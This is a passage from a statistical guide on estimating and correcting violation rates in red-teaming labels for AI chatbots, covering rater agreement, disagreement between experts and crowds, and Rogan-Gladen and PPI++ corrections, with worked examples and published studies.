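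The team can't detect any of this from its own labels. Two raters' yes/no labels give three independent numbers, but a full model has seven unknowns: the true rate, two sensitivities, two specificities and two covariances. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* counts the same seven and uses prior information on at least four of them. A red team without such information needs labels from raters outside the team.

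### Checking a team against outsiders

Raters from outside the team are the most useful addition, provided their errors are likely to differ from the team's. Two more graduates of the same training course would satisfy the rule about working separately but would probably share the team's blind spot. Better candidates have learned the written policy without the team's examples or chat history, and know kinds of language or subjects that the team does not.

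With two or more raters on each side, a team can compare agreement within and between groups. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, proposed a coefficient for this purpose, which they call cross-kappa. It has the usual form, 1 − Do/De, but every pair of labels takes one label from each team. For yes/no labels:

- Do is the share of cross-team pairs on the same response that disagree.
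- De is the disagreement that chance would produce given each team's own flagging rate, q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁).

Wong and colleagues tried it on judgments of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur watched the same videos and marked the emotions they saw. Some of the results were:

| Emotion | Teams | Kappa within each team | Cross-kappa | Normalised cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
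| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

On contentment, raters agreed moderately well within each team but showed no detectable agreement between the two teams, which neither team's ratings alone could have revealed.

The last column divides cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two internal kappas, to separate disagreement between the teams from noise within them. The teams hardly agreed on awe, but neither did the members of each team. The normalised value of 0.69 suggests that the teams saw the videos in fairly similar ways, with a lot of noise, whereas they saw different things when rating contentment.

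For a violation rate, the unnormalised value is more useful because it can go into the odds bound. Suppose a second team catches 40% of violations, like the team with the blind spot, but knows different insults. Both teams report 8%, and each has an internal alpha of 0.87. Two labels, one from each team, disagree on 96 of 1,000 responses, compared with 147 expected by chance, so cross-kappa is 1 − 96/147, or 0.35. With that value, the bound again allows a true rate of up to 20%. The drop from 0.87 to 0.35 is also a sign that the first team's internal agreement comes largely from something its members share.

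A high cross-kappa is weaker evidence than a low one, because two teams that both overlook a coded slur will agree about it. The comparison can reveal only errors that differ between the teams, and a low value doesn't identify which team is mistaken. Wong and colleagues also leave open how sensitive cross-kappa is when one label is much more common than the other, as is normal in red-teaming. They suggest a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty, and a team should resample whole chats or prompt families, as it would for alpha.

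Wong and colleagues recommend having a second team of trusted annotators relabel a random subset of the items. If the original team's internal agreement is much higher than the trusted group's, that may be a sign of collusion or of instructions that oversimplify the task. Much lower agreement may reflect unclear instructions, unequal qualifications or simply a more varied group.

### Keeping discussion without losing the measurement

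Banning all discussion would make labels less accurate. In *STAR*, some disagreements arose because raters read the instructions differently, for instance on whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules. Raters can't resolve a question like that by labelling alone. Discussion also lets raters share what they know, so one who recognises "88" can explain it to the others.

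*Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* argues for having raters discuss their judgments. Three reviewers independently rated the strength of published studies, with an alpha of only 0.16, and then agreed on a consensus rating. In 21 of 27 cases, the consensus equalled the lowest of the three independent ratings, and in the other six it was one step higher. The review takes this as strong evidence that discussion finds problems that individuals miss. That is plausible, since a flaw is often obvious once someone points it out. But the same pattern would appear if the harshest reviewer usually won the argument, and the review had no trusted ratings to check against. A red team whose consensus followed its strictest member would report something close to the "any flag counts" rate, which in the last section's example was 19% when the true rate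 was 10%.

Isolating raters could also harm them. Ganguli and colleagues set up the Slack channel because professionals who manage exposure to harmful content had advised them to build a sense of community among the reviewers. The survey results were reassuring. On a scale from 0 to 4, reviewers rated feeling upset at 0.31 on average and feeling attentive at 1.73. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the channel was responsible. Still, protecting an agreement statistic is not a good enough reason to make people read hundreds of abusive conversations alone.

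*STAR* shows one way to combine separate judgment with an exchange of reasons. Both annotators explained their ratings in writing. When their ratings were two or more steps apart on the four-point scale, a third person read the dialogue and both explanations, then added a rating and an explanation. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings. In the examples they inspected, the third person typically weighed both arguments instead of simply choosing one. The third rating is useful for reaching a verdict, but it should not enter the alpha for the first two because it was not made independently of them. The published alpha covers "all annotators", so it is unclear whether it includes the third ratings.

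Most of the conflict disappears if the team controls when people talk about cases:

1. The team discusses practice responses as freely as it likes, revises the written policy, and excludes those responses from the reported figures.
2. Raters label a new batch separately. The chat channel stays open for support, breaks and technical faults, but not for cases from the batch. A rater who needs to stop or skip a transcript can do so, and the tool records the reason.
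3. Questions about the policy go to a coordinator, who uses them to revise the instructions for the next batch. This follows Krippendorff, who would treat new codes proposed by coders as suggestions for later coding.
4. The software locks and dates each first label. The team calculates alpha from these labels only.
5. Raters then discuss the disputed responses and a random sample of those on which they agreed. Their second labels go in a separate column.
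6. Outsiders label a random part of the same batch without seeing either column.

If raters discuss Monday's cases, their first labels on Tuesday will reflect that conversation, even if those labels are locked before Tuesday's discussion. Comparing the team's labels with the outsiders' helps to detect this influence and to interpret a rise in agreement after discussion. If the team's second labels agree more than the first did, both with each other and with the outsiders' labels, the discussion probably clarified the policy or corrected mistakes. If only the agreement within the team has risen, the members may just have settled on a shared reading that nobody else would reach from the written policy.

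The team should publish the violation rates from the labels given before and after discussion. If the rate goes from 6% to 9% after discussion, it has risen by half with no change in the model, and readers need to know which figure they are comparing with another team's.

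## Whether disagreement comes from expertise, unclear criteria or different values

Raters may disagree because one of them knows something the others don't, because the policy is unclear, because they hold different views about what is harmful, or because somebody was careless. Alpha doesn't show which of these is the cause, and a remedy for one can do damage if the real cause is another.

Suppose a specialist and two generalists label the same 100 responses, some of which give advice about medicines. The specialist, a pharmacist, flags 20. Each generalist flags 8, all of them among the specialist's 20, and the generalists agree on 7:

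| Flagged by | Responses |
|---|---|
| All three | 7 |
| The specialist and one generalist | 2 |
| The specialist alone | 11 |
| Nobody | 80 |

Alpha for all three raters is 0.59, too low by Krippendorff's standards. If the team drops the specialist's labels as outliers, alpha for the two generalists is 0.86, well above his stricter threshold. The violation rate depends heavily on this choice: it is 20% using the specialist's labels, 9% using the majority label, and 8% using only the generalists' labels.

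If the specialist is right, each generalist missed 12 of the 20 violations, and the team has thrown away the only labels that identified 11 of them. The odds bound does not reveal the problem, because the generalists mostly miss the same violations. For the two generalists, with an alpha of 0.86 and a rate of 8%, the bound allows a true rate of at most 9.1%. Pairing the specialist with either generalist gives an alpha of only 0.50 and an average rate of 14%, and the bound then runs from about 8% to 24%, which includes the true rate of 20%.

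The specialist could also be wrong. The table could look the same if a pharmacist had flagged every mention of a prescription drug, even though the policy forbids only dangerous advice.

### Narrowing down the cause

The easiest check is to compare the raters' flag rates. Here the specialist flags 20% of responses and the other two raters flag 8% each. Flag rates are comparable only if the raters labelled the same responses or received them at random. Equal rates don't rule out disagreement, because two raters can each flag 10% of responses without flagging any of the same ones.

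Alpha is 0.86 between the two generalists and 0.50 between the specialist and either generalist, so the specialist accounts for most of the disagreement. Similar values for all three pairs would have pointed to an unclear policy or to responses that are hard to judge. The specialist flagged all nine responses that a generalist flagged. Someone who flagged 20 at random would do that less than once in ten million attempts, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the specialist's extra flags. The specialist either notices more problems or has a lower threshold for flagging them.

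Alpha for each category of harm can help to separate those two explanations. Suppose 30 of the responses give health advice and the labels divide as follows:

| | Health advice | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 30 | 70 |
| Flagged by the specialist | 12 | 8 |
| Flagged by each generalist | 2 | 6 |
| Flagged by the specialist alone | 10 | 1 |
| **Alpha for all three** | **0.25** | **0.84** |

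The pharmacist is noticeably stricter than the others only on health, which suggests specialist knowledge or a stricter personal rule about medicines. Each category has so few flags that these alphas are very uncertain, and they are mainly useful for showing the team which cases to read.

The last check is to read the disputed responses alongside the raters' written reasons. Another pharmacist can verify a factual claim such as "This dose is dangerous with a common blood thinner", whereas "A chatbot should never discuss medicines" is a rule that may not be in the policy. The generalists' reasons for passing a response matter just as much, because "I didn't know the drug" and "the advice came with a warning" need different remedies.

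The labelling tool should require a reason for every disputed label, since voluntary comments come from an unrepresentative minority. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues studied 637 people who rated the safety of AI-generated images and could add comments. They commented on 16.8% of the images they rated. A third of the raters never commented, while 14% left more than 20 comments each. The comments still showed, as the labels could not, that raters often objected to distorted faces, poor image quality or a mismatch between the prompt and the picture, none of which was among the listed harms. A red-teamer may similarly flag a response because it is badly written or creepy.

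#### Stable differences and momentary lapses

None of these checks can reliably separate a rater's settled opinion from a bad afternoon. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = β + ρ + σ

Here β comes from the item, ρ from the rater's stable tendencies, and σ from temporary conditions such as fatigue. In one illustration, a rater without medical expertise makes a stable error by twice rejecting a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures. The same rater has a lapse and gives two different answers about whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth. An ambiguous item, such as a claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, can mislead even careful raters.

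A team can estimate how often raters lapse by giving each rater some of the same responses a few weeks later, without saying that they are repeats. If the pharmacist flags the same ten health responses again, fatigue did not cause those flags. Repeat labels cannot show whether a stable difference between raters comes from knowledge, a misreading of the policy or a different view of harm.

### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

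Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) made a similar diagnosis with real data in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. Three psychiatrists separately scored 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. They used a shared rubric with eight factors, each scored from 1 to 5, and had practised using it together for 90 minutes. Alpha ranged from 0.21 for active listening to −0.20 for "boundaries", which covered how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. Scores varied most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on those about attention disorders.

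On boundaries, one psychiatrist's scores averaged 3.8 and another's averaged 2.1. The stricter one gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. This difference in strictness can explain the negative alpha. If one rater always gave a 2 and another always gave a 4, alpha would be about −1, even though they never ranked two responses in opposite orders.

Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because they used different criteria. The stricter one gave a high score only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot did not claim to provide therapy and suggested professional help.

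Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication cannot resolve such a dispute, because one expert would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. This persuasively explains why the psychiatrists differ, but raters can apply a rule without endorsing it. A rubric requiring the response to state that it comes from an AI would probably have brought the scores much closer. The researchers did not test a revised rubric, and they acknowledge that further calibration might help.

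The choice of rule would greatly change the result. If any score below 3 counts as a failure, the stricter psychiatrist failed at least 92% of the responses and the more lenient one almost none. Rewriting the rubric to match either psychiatrist's standard could raise agreement, but whoever rewrote it would be deciding the question of values on which the psychiatrists differed.

### STAR and the effect of who is on the panel

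In *STAR*, a red-teaming exercise at Google DeepMind, Weidinger and colleagues matched annotators to the subject of the dialogues. Medical professionals rated dialogues that tested medical rules, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, both annotators normally belonged to the group that the red-teamer had been told to target. Weidinger and colleagues justify this demographic matching by arguing that members of a group are more likely to recognise insults aimed at it and that their judgment of those insults is more legitimate. The first reason treats group members as experts, while the second gives them a special right to decide.

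To test the effect, the researchers deliberately gave some of the dialogues to people outside the targeted group. The table below shows how often each kind of annotator judged that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule:

| Rule | Members of the targeted group | Other annotators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
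| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The paper's text gives the combined figures as 45% and 30%. The 30% is probably a mistake, because outsiders' rates of 41% on each rule cannot combine to 30%. The difference is therefore more likely to be six percentage points than fifteen.

Replacing outsiders with members of the targeted group would raise the reported rate for hate speech from 41% to 50% with no change in the model. A panel with equal numbers of each would report about 45%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because most dialogues went to only one of the two groups, so they were partly judging different material. Comparing the groups on the 17% of dialogues that both rated would avoid this problem.

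Members of the targeted group and outsiders tended to object to different things. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model let a user's prejudiced remark go unchallenged, and to pass a response because it included a disclaimer. Some of these differences may come from experience, but a policy could specify whether leaving a prejudiced remark unchallenged counts as a violation and whether a disclaimer excuses a stereotype.

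Alpha across the exercise was only 0.50, even though the annotators of a dialogue usually shared the relevant profession or demographic group, so much of the disagreement must have been within groups. Whether red-teamers belonged to the group they targeted made no detectable difference to their success rate. They got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts against their own group and 29% of attempts against others.

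#### Arbitration

Weidinger and colleagues accept that several views of a dialogue can be legitimate, but argue that red-teaming has to produce clear safety recommendations. They therefore sent ratings two or more steps apart to a third person, the arbitrator, who had to meet the same matching requirements as the annotators.

The arbitrators' explanations help diagnose disagreements because they often identify the disputed word, and a word that is disputed repeatedly needs a definition in the policy. Several disputes were about what it means to "promote" a stereotype. Weidinger and colleagues quote an annotator who passed a story about violence against slaves because it described the violence without encouraging it. Other disputes were about whether activities such as bull riding were "dangerous".

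Sending a dialogue to arbitration only when its ratings differ by at least two steps is not well suited to measuring a violation rate. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably did not break the rule" are one step apart, so a dialogue with these ratings never went to an arbitrator, although the annotators had reached opposite verdicts. A team that publishes a yes/no rate should arbitrate whenever the verdicts differ.

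### Experts and a large crowd

*DICES* is a larger counterpart to the pharmacist example. In one part of the dataset, 104 people from different demographic groups all rated the same 350 adversarial conversations, which Google's trust and safety experts also labelled. *DICES Dataset* reports that the expert label and the crowd's majority verdict differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of conversations only the experts chose "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd did, so the experts' overall unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher.

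The experts may have recognised dangers that most people missed. They also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have applied rules that the crowd understood differently. One expert gave each label and five others verified it, which is weaker evidence than six separate judgments. The gap is specific to this sample, which the researchers chose to contain many unsafe conversations.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* looks for the causes of disagreement in these ratings without asking anyone for reasons. It notes that people often cannot report accurately how they made a decision. Its method works as follows:

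1. A language model marks which concepts appear in each conversation, such as "false claims" or "model changes the subject".
2. For each rater, an algorithm learns simple rules that predict which combinations of concepts that rater calls unsafe.
3. The researchers compare these rules with rules learned from the expert labels, then read the conversations where they differ.

Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, even when the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled the examples of all three patterns as safe. The study attributes the first pattern to raters misunderstanding the task and the other two to an unclear policy.

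The instructions may also partly explain the first pattern. The raters' screen highlighted the chatbot's last response, but *DICES Dataset* describes the questions as asking whether the "conversation" contained harmful content. The reanalysis also appears to include all 123 original raters, although *DICES Dataset* excluded 19 of them for poor work, such as answering too fast or giving every conversation the same label.

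The study also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The study does not claim that age caused the difference and warns against predicting anyone's judgment from their group. The policy could settle this case too by specifying whether a chatbot must correct a false belief. People might then apply the rule in the same way and still disagree about whether it was a good one.

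### Is disagreement error or evidence?

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement among annotators often reflects real ambiguity in the material, challenging the traditional view in machine learning that it is noise around one correct label. Barbara Plank later named such differences "human label variation". *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of how people label sexism in Arabic, describes other researchers who go further and want datasets to preserve all annotators' opinions instead of reducing them to one label.

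There is good evidence that carelessness does not explain all disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI responses. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases.

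Recent papers rarely defend the view that all disagreement is error, and the open question is how to separate error from genuine variation. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises earlier work for overlooking that the same set of labels contains both, and describes an "acceptable variation" that can differ between parts of a dataset. *DICES* was designed to preserve diverse opinions, but about 15% of its raters were still removed as unreliable. The *DICES* paper also calls for more work on distinguishing sincere differences of belief from mistakes and poor task design.

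#### What a violation rate means on each view

If each response has one correct label, the violation rate estimates a single true rate, p. Disagreement is a sign that some labels are wrong, and a higher alpha is better as long as raters aren't making the same mistakes. In the pharmacist example, the panel's average rate of 12% would be wrong if the true rate were 20%.

If different judgments are legitimate, a response has no single correct label, and the relevant measure is the share of people who would call it a violation. The violation rate is the average of these shares, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person would flag a randomly chosen response. This rate depends on the population as well as the model, so readers need to know which population it refers to. The 12% rate would be correct for a population in which one person in three is a pharmacist, but very few populations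 have that many pharmacists.

On this view, the rate should also be published with a measure of how opinion divides. Suppose two models both have a rate of 10%. Everyone objects to the same tenth of the first model's responses, while the same tenth of people object to every response from the second. Alpha is 1 for the first model and about 0 for the second. The first has a fault that its developer can find and fix, while the second consistently offends a minority. *PluriHarms* (2026) warns that averaging away such differences risks imposing one narrow set of values on everyone.

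The source of disagreement among red-teamers depends on the type of violation. A generalist who passes a dangerous drug combination because they don't recognise it has made an error, and treating that error as a difference in perspective would leave a wrong label in the data. The case for preserving disagreement is much stronger for stereotypes and insults, where part of the harm lies in how people receive the words. Even there, the team should first check that the raters understood the criteria the same way.

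### A remedy for each cause

| Likely cause | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater contradicts their own earlier labels or works implausibly fast | Retrain or replace the rater and have someone else relabel the work |
| Unclear policy | Reasons turn on the same word or kind of case | Revise the rubric and retest on fresh responses |
| Expertise | Disputes cluster in one subject and the reasons contain facts that others can check | Send that subject to qualified raters |
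| Different values | Raters understand the rule and the facts alike but weigh the harm differently | Report rates by group, or have the policy's owner choose a rule openly |

#### Revising the rubric

A revised rule should answer the disputed question directly and give an example on each side of the line. If the dispute is whether fiction can promote a stereotype, the rule could read, "A story breaks the rule if the narrator presents the stereotype as true, but not if a character is shown to be wrong for believing it." Two people can at least apply that wording, whereas "Consider the context" would not settle the question.

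The raters then have to label new responses independently, because if they relabel the old ones, they may just remember what the group decided. The new sample has to be drawn in the same way as the original and include ordinary responses as well as difficult ones. If the team retests only the responses that raters disagreed on the first time, agreement will probably rise even if the revision did nothing, because some of those disagreements were lapses that are unlikely to recur.

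The retest should also include someone who took no part in the revision, to check that the new wording works without relying on what the original raters remember from revising it. Once the rubric passes, the team has to relabel every response the new rule could affect before publishing a rate. Otherwise, the rate would mix labels from two policies.

#### Sending cases to qualified raters

One specialist's labels can't show whether another specialist would agree. Before relying on the pharmacist's labels, the team should ask a second pharmacist from outside the team to label the same 30 health responses without seeing the first set of labels. Good agreement would suggest that the extra flags reflect professional knowledge, although two pharmacists can share a mistaken habit.

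If the second pharmacist confirms the first one's labels, the team can use those labels for the health responses and the majority vote for the rest. This gives 12 violations among the health responses and 7 among the rest, or 19% overall, compared with 9% when the majority vote is used for every response.

The team should choose cases for the specialist by subject, before anyone labels them. If the two generalists sent the specialist only the responses they disagreed on, the specialist would see 2 of the 100 responses and none of the 11 violations that both generalists had missed.

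#### Reporting rates by group

When raters disagree because their values differ, the team can publish a separate rate for each group, with the number of raters and responses used to calculate it. If it also publishes a combined rate, it should state how much weight each group received. *STAR* in effect gives full weight to the targeted group on hate speech. That weighting is defensible for deciding whom a response insults, but others are possible, so readers should also see the rate from raters outside the group.

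Raters can be grouped by approach as well as by demographics. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they begin, then reporting the ratings by approach. In their study, this would have meant separate boundary scores for psychiatrists who require an explicit disclaimer and those who don't. The researchers also recommend closer human review when raters strongly disagree, which makes sense for responses about suicide whatever the cause of the disagreement.

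A group's rate means little unless the group has several members. If a panel has one woman and two men, an apparent gender difference could just as easily be a difference between individuals.

### Models that estimate each rater's severity or accuracy

Statistical models can do some of this diagnosis automatically. A mixed-effects model estimates how inclined each rater is to flag responses in general, which researchers often call severity:

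log-odds that a rater flags a response = baseline + rater's severity + response's tendency to attract flags

The model treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how much severity varies across that pool. When raters have labelled different responses, it can adjust for some of them having been given worse ones, as long as their assignments overlap. It doesn't estimate accuracy, so it would show that the pharmacist was severe but not whether that severity was justified.

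Three raters are too few to estimate the spread of severity in the pool. Even if their severities were known exactly and severity in the pool followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate. A small panel should publish each rater's flag rate instead.

Dawid and Skene proposed a model in 1979 that does estimate accuracy, without needing any correct labels to start from. For yes/no labels, it gives each rater their own sensitivity and specificity and proceeds in a loop:

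1. Start with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority verdicts.
2. Estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity against that guess.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each response is a violation, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

For the 100 responses in the pharmacist example, the model gives these results:

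| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Each generalist | 0.875 | 1.00 |

The estimated true rate is 9.1%, and the model's estimates reproduce the table of labels exactly. But if the specialist is right, the true rate is 20%, each generalist's sensitivity is only 0.40, and the model has made the same mistake as the majority vote. The model assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated, so the generalists' close agreement raises their estimated accuracy, and nearly all of the specialist's extra flags are counted as false alarms.

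The mistake can't be detected from the labels. Three raters' yes/no labels provide seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns (the true rate and two error rates per rater), so no data is left to test the assumption. Two raters provide only three numbers for five unknowns, so the model has no unique solution. More raters would allow some checks, but adding generalists with the same gap in their knowledge would only increase the model's confidence. An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, which adds more unknowns.

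*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) accounts for legitimate minority views by letting each group of raters have its own correct label for each item. The model still estimates how often each person departs from their group's label, so it can discount careless work without discarding the group's view. In simulations, Dawid and Skene's model and similar methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels as the minority and majority disagreed more often, while *NUTMEG* remained accurate for both groups. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one correct label.

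In those simulations, 150 raters, about 30 of them in the minority, gave 2,500 labels to 500 items. A red team with one pharmacist could treat the pharmacist as a group of one, but the model would then have no other pharmacist's labels to help distinguish a professional judgment from a slip. Ivey and colleagues also have to specify which group each rater belongs to, so the model can't identify that the important division was between people who knew the drug and people who didn't.

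A small panel can still make these models more informative if all the raters label the same random set of responses, each labels some of them twice, and the set is large enough for each rater to flag several dozen. Most importantly, the panel needs outside experts to label some of the responses, including some that every rater passed and some that at least one flagged. In the pharmacist example, expert labels for just the 11 responses that only the specialist flagged would mostly settle the question that the model got wrong.

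## Correcting the violation rate and reporting it

A team can use expert labels to correct the violation rate as well as to settle disputes between raters. If experts label a random sample of responses, including some that every rater passed, the team can estimate how often its raters miss violations and how often they flag acceptable responses. It can then adjust the violation rate for both kinds of error.

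### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen pointed out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have the disease. Their correction takes the earlier equation for the reported rate, q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p), and solves it for the true rate:

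p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts 1 − Sp, the rate that raters would report for a model with no violations. The denominator is J, the factor by which the raters' errors shrink any difference in the true rate.

Suppose the reported rate is 11.5%, and the raters' sensitivity is 0.70 and their specificity 0.95. The raters would flag 5% of responses even if none were violations. Subtracting that leaves 6.5%, and dividing by 0.65 (sensitivity + specificity − 1) gives a corrected rate of 10%.

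Because most responses are harmless, the corrected rate depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. With specificity at 0.93 or 0.97, the corrected rate is 7.1% or 12.7%. Moving sensitivity by the same amount, to 0.68 or 0.72, gives 10.3% or 9.7%. An error in specificity changes the corrected rate about nine times as much as an equal error in sensitivity here, and would change it about 99 times as much at a true rate of 1%.

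*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, and estimated the judge's sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. At those values, correction leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%. The study reports the raw and corrected rates side by side.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of Pinterest views that go to content that breaks a policy. If that share is 0.1%, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches a tenth of the reported rate. By that rule, a red team whose raters wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses should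 correct any reported rate of 10% or less.

### Getting Se and Sp from reference labels

Suppose raters label 2,400 responses from one model, one label each, and flag 276 of them (11.5%). Experts then label a random 400 of the same responses without seeing the raters' labels:

| | Experts: violation | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater flagged it** | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| **Rater passed it** | 12 | 342 | 354 |
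| **Total** | 40 | 360 | 400 |

In the calibration sample, the raters flagged 28 of the 40 violations that the experts identified, a sensitivity of 0.70. They passed 342 of the 360 harmless responses, a specificity of 0.95.

Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* that medical studies usually confirm only the cases that tested positive. A red team that checked only the responses its raters flagged could not calculate sensitivity (Se).

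The team can have experts check a larger share of the flagged responses, as long as it records each response's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) calls this a randomized audit. Checking more of the flagged responses usually brings only a small gain. In the paper's simulations, a plain random audit had only about 8% more variance than the ideal one.

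#### Negative estimates and a small J

The corrected rate is negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimated false alarm rate. A true rate cannot be negative, so either the calibration sample was too small or it came from different material.

In an example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 225 pregnant women surveyed in East Africa tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of the test's specificity, because the study that checked the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. With no false positives among the 32, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been −1.0%.

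A mismatch between samples can produce impossible results. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, the violation rate for ordinary requests was 11%. Correcting it with the error rates from the benchmark's calibration set would have given about −59%. A team that gets a slightly negative estimate can report the rate as zero, along with an upper limit and the uncorrected rate. A strongly negative estimate means that the error rates do not apply to the responses being measured.

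Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error, so when J is small, the corrected rate is less precise even if it looks plausible. At J = 0.2, random variation in the reported rate becomes five times as large in the corrected rate. At J = 0, raters are equally likely to flag a violation and a harmless response, so the reported rate contains no information about the true one.

### Carrying the calibration error into the interval

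Se and Sp are estimates, so the interval around a corrected rate has to reflect their uncertainty too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which deals with AI judges, use this formula:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of responses behind the reported rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless responses and violations in the calibration sample. The formula is for separate samples, so n in the example is 2,000, the number of responses the experts did not label. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Half of the variance comes from the specificity term and about a quarter from each of the other two terms.

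Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds a few imaginary labels to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples. This version gives an interval of 5.7% to 14.7% for the example. A team that treated Se and Sp as exact would report an interval about half as wide, 7.8% to 12.2%.

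If several responses come from one chat, the team should bootstrap whole chats, as it would for alpha. Here it should do so in both samples, recalculating Se, Sp and the corrected rate each time.

### When the reference labels do better alone

The experts found 40 violations in a random sample of 400, so their labels alone also give a rate of 10%. The interval for that estimate is 7.1% to 12.9%, which is narrower than the interval for the corrected rate, so using the raters' other 2,000 labels did not make the estimate more precise.

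Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than reference labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of labels from the judge. Combined with the earlier formula for alpha under unrelated errors, their condition requires alpha for two such raters to be above 0.5. Here it is 0.37, so collecting more labels from these raters would not make the correction more precise than the reference labels alone. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition. One judge did on an easier benchmark.

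Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of both sets of labels. It starts from the raters' rate and subtracts the average difference between the raters' and the experts' labels in the calibration sample. A refinement called PPI++ gives the raters' labels less weight when they are less accurate. In their paper on noisy AI judges, Chen and colleagues show that for yes/no labels PPI++ is equivalent, in large samples, to a calculation that needs no special software:

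1. The experts upheld 28 of 46 flags (61%) and found violations in 12 of 354 passes (3.4%).
2. Applied to all 2,400 responses, those shares give 276 × 28/46 = 168 violations among the flags and 2,124 × 12/354 = 72 among the passes.
3. The corrected rate is 240/2,400, or 10%.

The interval is now 7.6% to 12.4%:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels, uncorrected | 11.5% | 10.2% to 12.8% |
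| Rogan-Gladen | 10.0% | 5.7% to 14.7% |
| Experts' labels alone | 10.0% | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| Experts' and raters' labels combined | 10.0% | 7.6% to 12.4% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and the only one that excludes 10%. Adding the raters' labels to the experts' reduces the variance by about alpha times the share of responses that only the raters labelled, here 0.37 × 0.83, or 31%. So if the raters' errors are unrelated, alpha is also a guide to how much their labels improve an estimate that already uses expert labels.

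Chen and colleagues compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with about 40 to 50 human labels for calibration in each comparison. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan-Gladen intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should.

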